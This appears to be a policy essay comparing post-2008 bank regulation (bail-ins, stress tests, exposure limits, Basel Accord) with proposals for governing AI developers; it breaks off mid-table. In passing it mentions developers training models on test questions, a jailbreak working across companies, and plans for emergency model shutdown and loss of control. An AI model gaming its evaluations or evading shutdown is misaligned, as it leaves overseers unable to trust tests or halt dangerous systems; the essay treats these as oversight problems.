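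Sacks's argument about substitutability is good but incomplete. Many customers can switch models, and somebody else could run a bankrupt company's data centres. But competitors may not have enough spare computing power to take on a leading developer's customers immediately. A firm that has built its products around one model may also need weeks to test another.

Having competitors that can replace a failed company does not protect those who lent it money. Shareholders can lose a great deal without starting a chain of failures, as happened when technology shares collapsed in 2000. Debt is more dangerous because a lender's own creditors may suffer too. The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that a fall in AI companies' share prices could lead to losses on loans because of the companies' growing links with credit markets. A cloud company or chipmaker that counted on a failed developer's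 orders might also struggle to pay for what it had built.

AI developers differ from banks in an important way: their investors cannot withdraw their money on demand, as Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did. If a company runs out of money over several months, a bankruptcy court has time to sell its parts and keep its services running, and the government can more easily refuse to help.

Governments also rescue companies for reasons unrelated to contagion. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, largely because it wanted advanced chips made in America. A leading AI developer with military customers could expect similar support even if its collapse would do little damage to the financial system. Lenders who expect a rescue will charge less interest, whatever the government's motive.

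The public may also have to pay for the harm AI companies cause to outsiders. In an interview published the same week as Friar's remark, Altman said that the government would probably end up as AI's insurer of last resort. He later explained that he meant disasters such as a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and said that governments should not write insurance policies for AI companies. But a developer that expects the public to pay for the worst accidents has less reason to prevent them, even if nobody rescues the company itself.

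The evidence so far does not justify calling any AI developer too big to fail in the way Citigroup was in 2008. Some cloud companies come closer because both banks and AI developers depend on them, but the largest are profitable enough that they are much more likely to have an outage than to go bankrupt.

### Designating firms or regulating activities

An alternative is to regulate a risky activity wherever it takes place. The US council's 2026 proposal gives two main reasons for trying this first. Regulating the activity addresses the risk across the whole system, so that business does not simply move from a designated firm to its competitors, and it leaves the work to regulators who already know the markets.

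The first reason is especially strong for structural risks, because stricter rules for one developer may just help its competitors. Thresholds create a similar problem, since a developer can train a model with slightly less computing power than the limit, or a platform can count its users in a way that keeps the total under the limit.

Activity rules also suit correlated exposure. In the earlier example of ten payment firms that share a model, none may be important enough to designate, but a rule about relying on a single model would apply to them all. The Congressional Research Service makes the related point that some insurers are as large as major banks, but few of their customers can withdraw money on demand, so the same amount of assets may carry less risk of a run.

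The approach is weak where nobody has the power to make the rules. The US council can recommend stricter standards for an activity, but regulators do not have to adopt them. Before 2008, state regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies, but much of the danger came from its dealings in other markets, where no regulator had a full view. The risk came from how the activities combined within one firm. An AI company that develops models, rents out computing power and runs agents for banks could be in the same position, with a different authority responsible for each business.

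A firm may also be so important that its failure would do serious harm even if it followed every rule for its industry. Designation then makes sense, because a supervisor can look at the whole company and plan for its failure in advance. The drawback is that lenders may infer from the list which firms the government would rescue. Prudential and MetLife both fought designation, though, which suggests they expected the stricter rules to cost them more than any implied guarantee would save.

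The two approaches can apply to the same company. Requiring every bank to be able to approve payments without its usual AI supplier would protect the banks if Tollgate, or any company that later took its place, failed. But a bank's supervisor might never learn that Tollgate and its two closest competitors all rent their computers from the same data centre. To find that out, a regulator needs the power to question the suppliers.

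## Choosing what to require: buffers, stress tests and plans for failure

A regulator that can question important suppliers still has to decide what to require of them. After 2008, bank regulators relied mainly on five tools: capital and debt that absorb losses, plans for orderly failure, stress tests, limits on exposure to any one counterparty, and central clearing. Each addresses particular ways that failure spreads, and some suit AI much better than others.

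### Money that absorbs the loss

Suppose a bank has assets worth 100, financed with 80 of deposits, 12 of long-term bonds and 8 of shareholders' money. If the assets lose 11, the shareholders' 8 is gone and the bank can't repay everyone in full. Before 2008, the government would have had to choose between a bankruptcy and a bailout. Under the newer rules, the authorities can cancel 3 of the bonds and turn the other 9 into shares. The bank reopens on Monday with assets of 89, deposits of 80 and capital of 9, and the former bondholders own it.

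This conversion is called a bail-in. The largest global banks must have capital and convertible debt worth at least 18 percent of their risk-weighted assets. The requirement limits contagion through unpaid debts, because depositors and other banks still get their money. It does less to stop a run, since depositors may withdraw their money before anyone has calculated the loss.

The FSB evaluated the too-big-to-fail reforms in 2021 and concluded that the largest banks could absorb more losses than before, that signs of moral hazard had weakened, and that the reforms' benefits exceeded their costs. It also found that obstacles to closing a large bank remained and that governments were still supporting some failing banks. No bank on the global list had yet been through a bail-in, so the FSB had to rely on indirect evidence such as capital ratios and borrowing costs.

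Mendonca and Baily (2026), a former adviser to California's governor and a former White House economist, are more confident in *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement*. They cite a sharp fall in American bank failures after the reforms. That is weak evidence for loss-absorbing debt, because most of the banks that failed after 2008 were small and the requirement covers only the largest. Failures also tend to decline after a crisis, once the weakest banks have gone. Banks outside the rule may provide better evidence. A former US financial research official, in a statement republished as InsuranceNewsNet's *Stress Testing*, argued that the deposit insurer could have saved billions if Silicon Valley Bank and other large failed banks had held more of this debt.

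Mendonca and Baily accept that none of the post-2008 tools applies directly to AI. In place of capital requirements, they would make important AI suppliers prove that they have spare capacity, that they can switch to backup systems, and that customers could replace them in practice. Tollgate, the imaginary company that checks bank payments, might have to run its model in two data centres, each able to handle the full load. Like capital, the second data centre would be expensive and would sit idle most of the time. It would protect customers from an outage but not from the model's mistakes, because both centres would approve the same fraudulent payments.

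### Credit Suisse and the unused plan

A resolution plan, or living will, describes how the authorities would handle a bank's failure: which services must continue, where cash would come from, and which debts they would convert into shares. It is meant to keep essential services running and to make it believable that the government would refuse to pay for a bailout.

Credit Suisse was the first bank on the global list to reach the point where the authorities might have used such a plan. Its deposits fell by CHF 138 billion in the last quarter of 2022, although its capital was still well above the legal minimum. In March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, customers began to leave again. The Swiss authorities had prepared a plan that would have turned about CHF 57 billion of bonds into shares.

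Swiss ministers feared that a bail-in would set off an international crisis, so the Swiss authorities arranged a merger instead. UBS, the country's other global bank, bought Credit Suisse for CHF 3 billion. The Swiss regulator wiped out about CHF 16 billion of a riskier type of bond. Central bank support reached CHF 168 billion, and the government guaranteed up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses. UBS gave up that guarantee five months later without using it.

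An FSB review that October found that the plan would have been a workable alternative, but it also identified problems, including uncertainty over how American securities law would apply to a bail-in. The reforms achieved something, since investors bore large losses. But when a government finally had the chance to use a global bank's plan, it preferred a buyer and public guarantees, and the buyer became even more important. In October 2025 a Swiss court put some of the investors' losses in doubt by ruling that wiping out the riskier bonds had been unlawful, and the regulator appealed.

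In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, the AI researcher Mehta (2026) proposes an AI counterpart: plans for retiring a model or shutting it down in an emergency. Writing these plans should reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. Mehta notes that Anthropic's early safety policy included commitments to pause or halt, but its 2026 rewrite replaced them with roadmaps and risk reports.

An AI developer would need one plan for bankruptcy and another for a dangerous model. In a bankruptcy, customers want the model to keep running, perhaps under a new operator, just as a bank's depositors want their payments to go through. If the model turns out to be dangerous, someone has to stop it quickly. Measures that help with bankruptcy, such as leaving copies of the model with other companies, could make an emergency shutdown harder. Customers need a way to manage without the model in either case.

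The Credit Suisse case also suggests that officials may abandon a plan if they are afraid to carry it out when the firm fails. A government might instead let a failing AI developer's largest competitor take it over, and end up with a more concentrated industry.

### What a stress test can find

A bank stress test begins with a hypothetical disaster, usually a deep recession. The bank supplies its data and the regulator's model calculates how healthy the bank would be afterwards, as the law professor Judge explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. A bank that would end up with too little capital usually has to stop paying dividends or buying back shares until it has more.

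When the United States ran the first of these tests in 2009, it found that 10 of 19 large banks needed a total of $75 billion in extra capital. The results helped restore confidence. Judge attributes much of their credibility to the $700 billion that Congress had already provided, some of which could go to any bank that failed to raise the money itself. Regulators hesitate to publish bad news if they have no way to contain the consequences. A Federal Reserve speech, republished by InsuranceNewsNet as *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), also gives much of the credit to the government's support.

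Other tests have been falsely reassuring. Two large Irish banks passed a European test in July 2010, four months before Ireland needed an international rescue. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the American mortgage companies, passed tests based on a model that their regulator had hardly updated, then needed $191 billion from the government. The harshest scenario assumed that house prices would fall by 13 percent, but they fell by 18 percent. Silicon Valley Bank was not yet required to take the Federal Reserve's test, but the 2022 scenario might not have revealed its exposure to rising interest rates anyway, because it assumed that rates would fall.

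Claudia Buch, the ECB's chief bank supervisor, points out in *Evidence-based supervision* (2025) that many tools for assessing risk rely on past data, so they may be least useful when supervisors most need to look ahead. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research group at the London School of Economics, recommends more exploratory scenarios and more reverse tests, which start from a bad outcome and work back to what could cause it. It favours publishing the details of tests, but only up to a point, because banks may adjust their behaviour to suit the tests. Similarly, AI developers could train a model on the questions it will be tested on.

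Mendonca and Baily suggest three scenarios for AI stress tests: a major cloud company fails, regulators act against a dominant model, or a geopolitical conflict interrupts the supply of chips. Financial firms that use AI for critical functions would have to show that they could cope. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary inquiry that AI-specific tests could be "extremely valuable", according to QA Financial's *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing*.

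The evaluations that developers run on their models measure what a model can do, such as whether it would help someone make a weapon, while these stress tests would measure whether the people and companies that depend on a model could cope if it failed. Judge's point about public money applies here too. If a test showed that a model used by half the country's banks had a serious flaw, publishing the result could make them all stop using it at the same time, so a regulator would want a replacement ready first.

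### The European Central Bank's tests

In 2024 the ECB tested how 109 banks would handle a severe but plausible cybersecurity incident. The test, described in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* by the ECB's Elderson (2026), was not specifically about AI. Two weeks after Elderson's account, in June 2026, The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026) made it look as though a supervisor had already run a large AI stress test. It reported that the ECB had put 109 banks through a severe AI-powered cyberattack, but that was almost certainly the 2024 test.

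MFSA's *ECB concludes cyber resilience stress test* (2024) summarises a scenario in which all of a bank's defences had failed and an attack had severely damaged the databases of its core systems. Banks in the test had to show how they would respond and recover, and 28 of them went through an actual recovery exercise and an inspection. The Star's *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024) reported that the ECB found banks had suitable procedures but told some to improve their backups, plans for staying open after an attack, and checks on outside suppliers.

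According to Elderson, banks have since dealt with almost three-quarters of the findings. But in November 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that the ECB's latest annual review had found deficiencies at 92 percent of banks.

The 2024 scenario would still be useful for AI-powered attacks. It assumes that the attacker has already got in, so it makes little difference whether a person or a machine found the way in. But AI could increase the number of victims. Elderson warns that a weakness in one widely used piece of infrastructure could quickly disrupt a whole sector. A bank that can restore its systems in two days when it is the only victim may take much longer if fifty others are calling the same repair company.

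In 2026 the ECB ran a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk, in which 110 banks each had to invent a crisis that would cut their capital by at least 3 percentage points, for example from 16 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. ABBL's *ECB reverse stress test puts geopolitical risk into focus* (2026) reports that 86 banks considered cyberattacks relevant and 57 ranked them as the main non-financial disruption.

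The most useful result for AI is about the banks' rescue plans. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) notes that many banks planned similar measures, which might work less well if they all took them at once. Finding this overlap required comparing answers from different banks.

The same could happen with AI backups. Suppose ten banks rely on one AI supplier, each needs 10 units of computing power, and all ten name the same backup supplier, which has 40 units to spare. Each bank's plan works on its own, but if the first supplier fails, only four banks can switch. A supervisor could find this problem by asking every bank what would stop its payments for two days and what it would do next, then comparing the answers.

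### Limits on dependence

International rules limit a bank's exposure to any one borrower to 25 percent of its core capital, or 15 percent if lender and borrower are both on the global list. In the earlier example of four banks with capital of 5 each, a 25 percent limit would let each bank lend 1.25 to each of the others, or 3.75 in all. Even if all three of a bank's borrowers failed and repaid nothing, it would survive with capital of 1.25. No chain of unpaid debts could start, but each bank would lend the others much less than the 9 it had lent before.

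The rule limits how much each bank can lend to a borrower, but not how much all banks together can lend to it. Archegos, an American investment fund, had borrowed from several banks to make large bets on the same few shares, and each bank could see only its own exposure. When Archegos collapsed in March 2021, the banks lost more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse.

Mendonca and Baily want similar limits on how far a financial firm may rely on one AI provider. They cite an estimate by the investment company Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 88 percent of the market for language models sold to businesses. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU*, the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, said in June 2026 that access to the most advanced models had stopped for 90 minutes over a weekend, a reminder of how heavily Europe depends on a handful of companies in one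 country.

A limit that makes each firm safer could make a joint failure more likely. Suppose five banks use supplier X for all their payment checks and five use supplier Y. If X fails, five banks have no checks and the other five carry on. A new rule then bars banks from sending more than half their checks to one supplier, so all ten split them between X and Y. Now a failure at X halves every bank's checking capacity. This is an improvement if banks can manage for a while at half capacity. But if each bank needs 60 percent of its checks to function, all ten stop instead of five. Beale and colleagues found the same conflict when banks diversify their investments.

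A better rule would take account of the whole market. A regulator could limit the share of payment checks that depend on one supplier, or require each bank to keep a slower method that uses no AI model. The slower method would also help protect against mistakes that models from different companies share.

### Central clearing

A clearing house stands between the two sides of each trade, so each side deals only with the clearing house. Suppose A owes B 100, B owes C 100, and C owes A 90. If all three debts go through a clearing house, A pays it 10, C receives 10, and B pays and receives nothing. If A fails, the clearing house is short by 10, whereas without it B would lose 100. The clearing house also collects a deposit from each member and keeps a shared fund for losses that the deposits do not cover.

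Clearing worked well when Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. The London clearing house LCH took about three weeks to deal with Lehman's $9 trillion of interest rate contracts, and used only about a third of the deposit Lehman had left with it. But a smaller default in 2018, by a Norwegian electricity trader at a Nasdaq clearing house, cost the other members about €107 million. Clearing reduces contagion between members but makes them all depend on one institution, as the Lamfalussy committee warned in 1990.

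An AI version could be a central exchange for software agents that buy services from each other. It would handle their payments, verify who they act for, hold deposits and suspend trading if something went wrong. This could limit unpaid bills but not the spread of false information or malicious instructions, which don't cancel out as debts do.

Mehta also proposes a government "clearinghouse" for information rather than trades. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities, thefts and similar problems to it. It would pass each report to a group of experts who had already prepared a response, and look for problems that appear at several companies at once.

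### Safer firms or a safer system?

In *The Macroprudential Myth*, the law professors Kress and Zhang (2024) use Archegos, among other cases, to challenge the usual account of the reforms, often repeated by officials, that regulators moved from protecting individual firms to protecting the system. They agree that the reforms made finance safer, but argue that most of the tools are larger versions of the old microprudential ones.

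Stress tests are a good example. Suppose a bank starts with capital worth 10 percent of its assets, loses half of it in the scenario, and needs 4.5 percent to pass. It passes with 5 percent. But if other banks respond to the same scenario by selling bonds that this bank also holds, the lower price might reduce its capital to 4 percent, and it would fail. Kress and Zhang object that the usual test leaves out such connections and feedback. They object similarly to rules that make each bank keep assets it can sell quickly, because these rules may protect the bank at the expense of the system.

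Better tests are possible. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, funds and insurers how they would react to a market shock, then told them how their combined reactions would affect prices and asked again. The Bank found that some funds were counting on loans that banks did not expect to make.

The AI Act and its Code of Practice have the same limitation. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk, as it defines the term, to evaluate the models, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the code, a company also decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and must not proceed with a model that exceeds that level. It normally brings in independent evaluators and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model. If a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the company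 must report this within two days.

| Bank rule | Kress and Zhang's view | Nearest duty in the AI Act or code |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests | Mainly microprudential | Evaluations of each model |
| Enough easily sold assets to survive a run | Mainly microprudential | None |
| Extra capital for global banks | Almost macroprudential | Stricter duties for the most advanced models |
| Extra capital during credit booms | Almost macroprudential | None |
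| Limits on exposure to one counterparty | Macroprudential | None |
| Central clearing | Macroprudential | None |

Developers must consider harms large enough to affect society, but each considers only what its own model might contribute. Ten companies could all comply while their models shared a weakness that none of their evaluations covered. The Act does not make a developer's duties stricter when its model resembles nine others, or when thousands of firms have no alternative to the same few models. Mehta likewise classes most current AI governance as microprudential, and gives the example of a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that works at several companies before any of them has finished its own review.

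Protecting one model at a time is the right approach when a single model could do the damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. The gap this approach leaves matters more for outages, shared errors and interactions between agents.

The AI Office could narrow this gap without a new law by comparing the reports it receives from many developers, as the ECB compared the plans of 110 banks. It might find, for example, that most companies rely on the same evaluation tool or expect the same cloud supplier to help in an emergency.

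### Buffers that tighten as AI improves

Mehta's main proposal is to set controls on AI models the way regulators set a bank's capital requirement, which rises with the riskiness of its assets. The proposal covers models that developers use inside their own companies, which are often more capable than the public ones and mostly fall outside current law. Three measures would determine how strict the controls are.

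The first estimates how much damage a model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two scores between 0 and 1, one for autonomy and one for reach. Mehta gives the example of a research agent that took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train. It scores 0.70 for autonomy. Its reach score is 0.15 because only about 400 researchers use it, though it can change code that later goes into products. The result is 3.15 × 10²⁵.

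The developer has disclosed little about the agent's tools, so the true scores could be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. Mehta uses these upper estimates, so a company that discloses less faces tougher controls. Here they give about 6.4 × 10²⁵, which moves the model past the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold into the strictest tier.

The second measure counts hours of testing, with less weight for testers who work for the developer or have limited access:

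| Tester | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| **Total** | **1,680** | | | **588** |

The strictest tier requires 1,000, so the model is 412 short. Closing that gap would take 412 more hours of work by independent testers with full access, or almost 1,400 by the developer's own team.

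The third measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1. This model scores 0.62, below the required 0.75. The developer would have to isolate it from most networks, stop it from changing product code, give it no new users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation. All the weights and thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has tested whether they would predict harm.

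Mehta would also tighten requirements for the whole industry when AI is advancing quickly and relax them when progress slows. The idea comes from the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up during credit booms. Regulators can release it in a slump, when losses arrive and banks would otherwise cut their lending. The comparison is weaker here than elsewhere in the proposal, because slower progress does not make existing AI models less capable or create losses for a buffer to absorb. Mehta defends relaxing the rules partly on political grounds, arguing that they are more likely to survive if they are not always getting stricter.

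Another problem is that the autonomy and reach scores compare each model with the most autonomous and most widely used ones, so no score would change if every developer gave its agents twice as much freedom. The Basel score for banks has the same weakness. Mehta's index of how fast AI is advancing also uses test results, which might reveal the change, but the main measure would miss the kind of shared build-up it is meant to detect.

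AI companies would have reason to manipulate the measures too. Banks that calculate their own risk-weighted assets have often chosen assumptions that make them look safer, so newer Basel rules require a bank's figure to be at least 72.5 percent of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives 100 and the bank's own model gives 50, the bank must use 72.5. Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring AI models, publication of both the company's figure and the standard one, and outside audits.

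### Capital has a unit and most AI harm does not

Bank capital works as a buffer because capital and losses are both measured in money. The same capital can cover losses from property loans, fraud or fines, so the regulator doesn't have to know in advance which will happen. An hour without a hospital's diagnostic system, a thousand unfair job rejections and a stolen AI model have no common measure, so no single reserve can cover all three.

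Capital can also be the wrong protection for a bank. In 2023 a ransomware attack hit the New York branch of ICBC, the world's largest bank by assets. Elderson recalls that the bank had plenty of capital but could not settle its US government bond trades normally, and reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick.

Supervisors already measure this kind of failure by how long it lasts. British rules require banks to decide how long each important service could be down before the outage caused intolerable harm, and to show that they can restore it sooner. A similar rule would make Mendonca and Baily's redundancy requirement much more precise. It might require Tollgate to restore payment checks within two hours, even if it lost its main data centre.

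Other harms are harder to measure or absorb:

| Harm | Possible measure | What could absorb it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Hours without service | A backup system or manual process | Many users may need the same backup |
| Wrong decisions | Number of errors, weighted by seriousness | Human review and a way to reverse decisions | Nobody may notice the errors |
| Stolen model | None agreed | Very little, once copies have spread | The thief can remove the safeguards |
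| Help with a weapon | None agreed | Emergency services and medical supplies | The developer controls neither |

Mehta proposes a score, measured in weighted computing power, that does not require measuring harm directly. It could help a regulator decide which models to examine first, but of two models with the same score, one might endanger a thousand job applicants and the other a city. Testing a model for twice as many hours does not make it twice as safe, whereas a bank with twice as much capital can absorb twice the loss.

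Mehta acknowledges the objection that ratios and tiers could give false assurance by making guesswork look rigorous, and replies that a pilot should test the measures before anyone relies on them. The pilot would be voluntary because the American agencies Mehta has in mind have no power to demand the reports.

When a bank's buffers fail, a central bank can still lend it almost unlimited amounts, as the Swiss National Bank did for Credit Suisse. Mehta points out that no comparable measure exists for a dangerous AI system that has already spread. A regulator can therefore tolerate some failures in a service that has a working backup, but it has to put most of its effort into prevention when the risk is theft, weapons or loss of control.

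## Changing the incentives that all competitors share

Buffers and backup plans limit the damage when a firm fails, but they leave firms with much the same reasons to take risks. In July 2007 Chuck Prince, then head of Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* that as long as the music was playing, "you've got to get up and dance". A few weeks earlier, according to the memoirs of Hank Paulson, then US Treasury secretary, Prince had asked officials at a dinner whether they could order banks not to take so much risk. Citigroup would have lost business if it had stopped alone, but an order would have held back its competitors too.

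Governments have a similar problem, because banks compete across borders and one country's rules bind only some of them.

### Why countries hesitated to act alone

A bank that holds more capital can lose customers to one that holds less. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, imagines two banks with assets of $100 each, whose shareholders demand a 50 percent return. A bank with $5 of capital has to earn $2.50 for them, while a bank with $2.50 of capital has to earn only $1.25, so it can charge customers less.

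American banks made this complaint in the 1980s, when the Latin American debt crisis had left the largest of them in trouble. According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, Congress agreed to give the International Monetary Fund $8.4 billion to help with the crisis, but wanted the banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that they already faced tough competition from Japan, so Congress tied the higher requirements to an international agreement.

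A simple game shows why each country would wait for the others. Suppose two countries each decide whether to make their banks hold more capital. If they choose the same rules, each country's banks earn 10. If only one is strict and requires more capital, its banks earn 5 and the other's earn 15. Banking crises cross borders, so they cost each country an average of 1 if both are strict, 4 if only one is, and 7 if neither is.

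| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 9 each | A gets 1, B gets 11 |
| **A is lax** | A gets 11, B gets 1 | 3 each |

Country A does better with lax rules whether country B is strict (11 instead of 9) or lax (3 instead of 1), and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose lax rules and get 3 each, when they would get 9 each if both were strict. A promise to be strict would not help, because each country would still gain 2 by breaking it.

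If a strict country shuts its markets to banks from a lax one, the lax country's payoff falls by 4. Breaking the promise then brings only 7, so both countries can safely stay strict. But if both start out lax, they have to tighten their rules together, because neither will do it alone when that would cut its payoff from 3 to 1.

American regulators acted much as the game predicts. They announced a joint proposal with the Bank of England in January 1987, then put off a final decision until more countries joined (Lichtenstein, 1988, *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence*). Twelve countries agreed on common rules that December, and the Basel Committee issued the final Accord in July 1988. International banks had until the end of 1992 to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. Besides making banks safer, the Committee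 wanted to "diminish one important source of competitive inequality".

In the game, both countries gain from an agreement. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the real agreement offered no joint gains. In their account, the United States wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, and other countries agreed only after it had used its power in financial markets to rule out the status quo. Foreign banks needed access to New York and London, so the joint proposal was both an invitation and a threat.

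### What the Accord achieved

*Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review for the Basel Committee, found that the average capital ratio of major banks in the member countries rose from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996. It rose most in countries that had started near or below the 8 percent minimum, as one would expect if the minimum was working. But common standards also made banks easier to compare, so investors may have pushed weak banks to raise capital. The review could not separate the effect of investor pressure from that of the minimum itself.

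They also found that banks were learning to get around the rule. A loan of 100 required capital of 8 whether the company borrowing it was one of the safest in the world or a heavily indebted start-up. The start-up paid more interest, so the rule favoured the riskier loan. Banks could also package loans into securities and sell them. By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had done this with about $200 billion of loans other than mortgages. Oatley points out that the safest loans were the cheapest to sell, so a bank could still meet the 8 percent requirement while the loans left on its books became riskier.

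The committee proposed a replacement in 1999 and published it in 2004. Oatley wrote during the negotiations that German officials had held up the proposals to protect an advantage for German banks. He concluded that international rules change too slowly for banking, and that countries should instead agree on broad goals, write their own rules and review one another's.

Jackson and colleagues found no persuasive evidence either way on whether the Accord had made competition fairer. Taxes, accounting rules and the cost of capital also differ between countries, and may matter more.

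The game assumes that one country's lax rules hurt other countries, which is disputed. Oatley saw no market failure that required common rules and thought governments mainly wanted to spare their own banks a disadvantage. But *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001) uses a mathematical model to show that regulators who act separately reach a worse result for everyone when their banking systems affect each other. The 2008 crisis supports their view. When Iceland's largest banks failed, hundreds of thousands of savers in Britain and the Netherlands had money in one of them, and both countries' governments had to step in.

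The evidence on whether lax rules win business is mixed. *Deregulation, Competition, and the Race to the Bottom* finds that after a US regulator exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending, those banks made more mortgages with risky features, such as payments so low that the debt kept growing. In counties where they had a large market share, their competitors did the same as far as state law allowed. But a research summary from the CFA Institute (2020) reports that Switzerland raised its capital standards and its banks gained market share in Europe, while less regulated German banks lost it. Customers may value a bank's safety, although two countries are too few to prove it. Governments may still be unwilling to tighten their rules alone if they overestimate how much business they would lose.

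### Limits on what banks do and how they pay

Capital rules make risk more expensive for every bank. After 2008, governments also restricted what banks could do with insured deposits and how they could pay the people who took the risks.

Since 2019 the largest British banks have had to keep their retail business in a separate company with its own capital. This ring-fence is meant to protect household deposits if a bank's investment arm fails. It also stops the bank from funding its trading with those deposits, which are cheap because the state insures them. Matthieu Chavaz and David Elliott, economists at the Bank of England, found that the affected banks moved into mortgages and offered less credit to large companies. Mortgages became cheaper, but smaller lenders outside the ring-fence faced more competition and took more risk, so some of the risk moved to them.

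The American Volcker rule bans banks from trading for their own profit. They may still hold securities to serve customers or to hedge, meaning to offset a risk they already have. But the same purchase can serve any of these purposes. In 2012, before the rule took effect, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades it had described as hedges.

Jussi Keppo and Josef Korte found that the banks most affected by the Volcker rule cut their trading more than other banks did, but that their overall risk did not fall. Jack Bao, Maureen O'Hara and Alex Zhou found that corporate bonds that had just lost their investment-grade rating became harder to sell after the rule took effect, because banks traded them less and other dealers did not fully replace the banks. In a crisis, that could make forced sales more damaging.

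Rules on pay address the incentives of individual bankers. From 2000 to 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales, and they kept it when the bank collapsed. If only one bank made its traders wait years for their bonuses, it might lose them to a competitor, so the rule had to apply to competitors too. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board told its members that banks should defer around 40 to 60 percent of senior staff's variable pay for at least three years, and cancel some of it if the profits it was based on turned out to be illusory.

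It is hard to tell how much deferral has reduced risk, because capital rules changed in the same years. In a model by Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp, moderate deferral makes managers more careful if they have good job offers elsewhere, but very strict deferral backfires because banks redesign the rest of the pay package. The EU went further and capped bonuses from 2014. Banks responded by raising salaries, which they could not take back after a loss.

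An AI law could copy the ring-fence more easily than the Volcker rule. Under a ring-fence, a company that develops new models and also runs AI services for hospitals might have to put the services in a subsidiary with its own money and computers, so that the services could continue if the research side went bankrupt. A rule that depended on a developer's purpose, such as research or commercial use, would cause the same disputes as the Volcker rule, because one model can serve both purposes.

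### Who watches the whole system

Before 2008 most financial regulators looked after one kind of firm or market. Governments then set up four bodies to look for dangers across the system. Their powers differ greatly:

| Body | What it can order | What it can only recommend |
|---|---|---|
| US Financial Stability Oversight Council | Federal Reserve supervision of an important non-bank | Stricter standards for an activity; the regulator must adopt them or explain why not |
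| European Systemic Risk Board | Nothing | Action by governments or regulators, which must act or explain |
| Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee | The use of certain tools, such as limits on mortgage lending and on banks' total borrowing | Almost anything else that would protect the financial system |
| FSB | Nothing | International standards, backed by reviews of its members |

Public explanation puts some pressure on a government, but not always enough. In 2016 the European Systemic Risk Board warned eight countries about house prices and household debt. Three years later it judged that six of them still had not done enough, and it issued them formal recommendations.

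The Financial Policy Committee has had more direct influence. In 2014, on its advice, British regulators limited loans of 4.5 or more times the borrower's income to 15 percent of a lender's new mortgages. A cautious lender no longer had to match a reckless one to keep its customers. In July 2025 the committee relaxed the limit so that an individual lender could exceed 15 percent as long as the share across all lenders stayed near it. The new version fits the macroprudential idea better because the committee is trying to control the total, but someone now has to prevent all lenders from exceeding 15 percent at once.

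None of the four bodies has general authority over AI developers. They can ask banks to prepare for failures in AI models, but they cannot set rules for how companies build or release those models.

### Four proposals for AI

Several proposals would create international rules for AI. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the company Inflection AI, call for a "technoprudential" approach modelled on macroprudential regulation. They propose three institutions: a scientific panel to establish the facts, an arms-control system centred on the United States and China, and a Geotechnology Stability Board. The board, which would resemble the FSB, would look for weaknesses, coordinate the response to AI crises, and have the authority to take down an extremely dangerous model or tell governments to do so.

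The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bankers on 31 August 2026. His most immediate concern was that the most advanced models would change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks. He asked governments to support the safe release of such models, and financial firms to make sure they could recover from an attack. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), that includes being able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing installed.

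The Next Web reported that in June 2026 Christine Lagarde called for global AI governance based on the Cold War agreements that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. She was worried about a financial crisis, and said such crises had destroyed more jobs and savings than technology ever had.

The newest proposal is from Britain, where Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November 2026 that the country would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts check how developers manage the risks; and AI serves the public and is kept from criminals and other bad actors.

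### The four conditions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what countries need before they can create common rules: a shared view of the problem, agreement on where to draw the line, technical means to monitor it, and the political means to punish violations credibly. They add that success is not guaranteed even then. The Basel Accord met these conditions unevenly, and the AI proposals meet few of them so far:

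| | Shared problem | Agreed line | Monitoring | Credible punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
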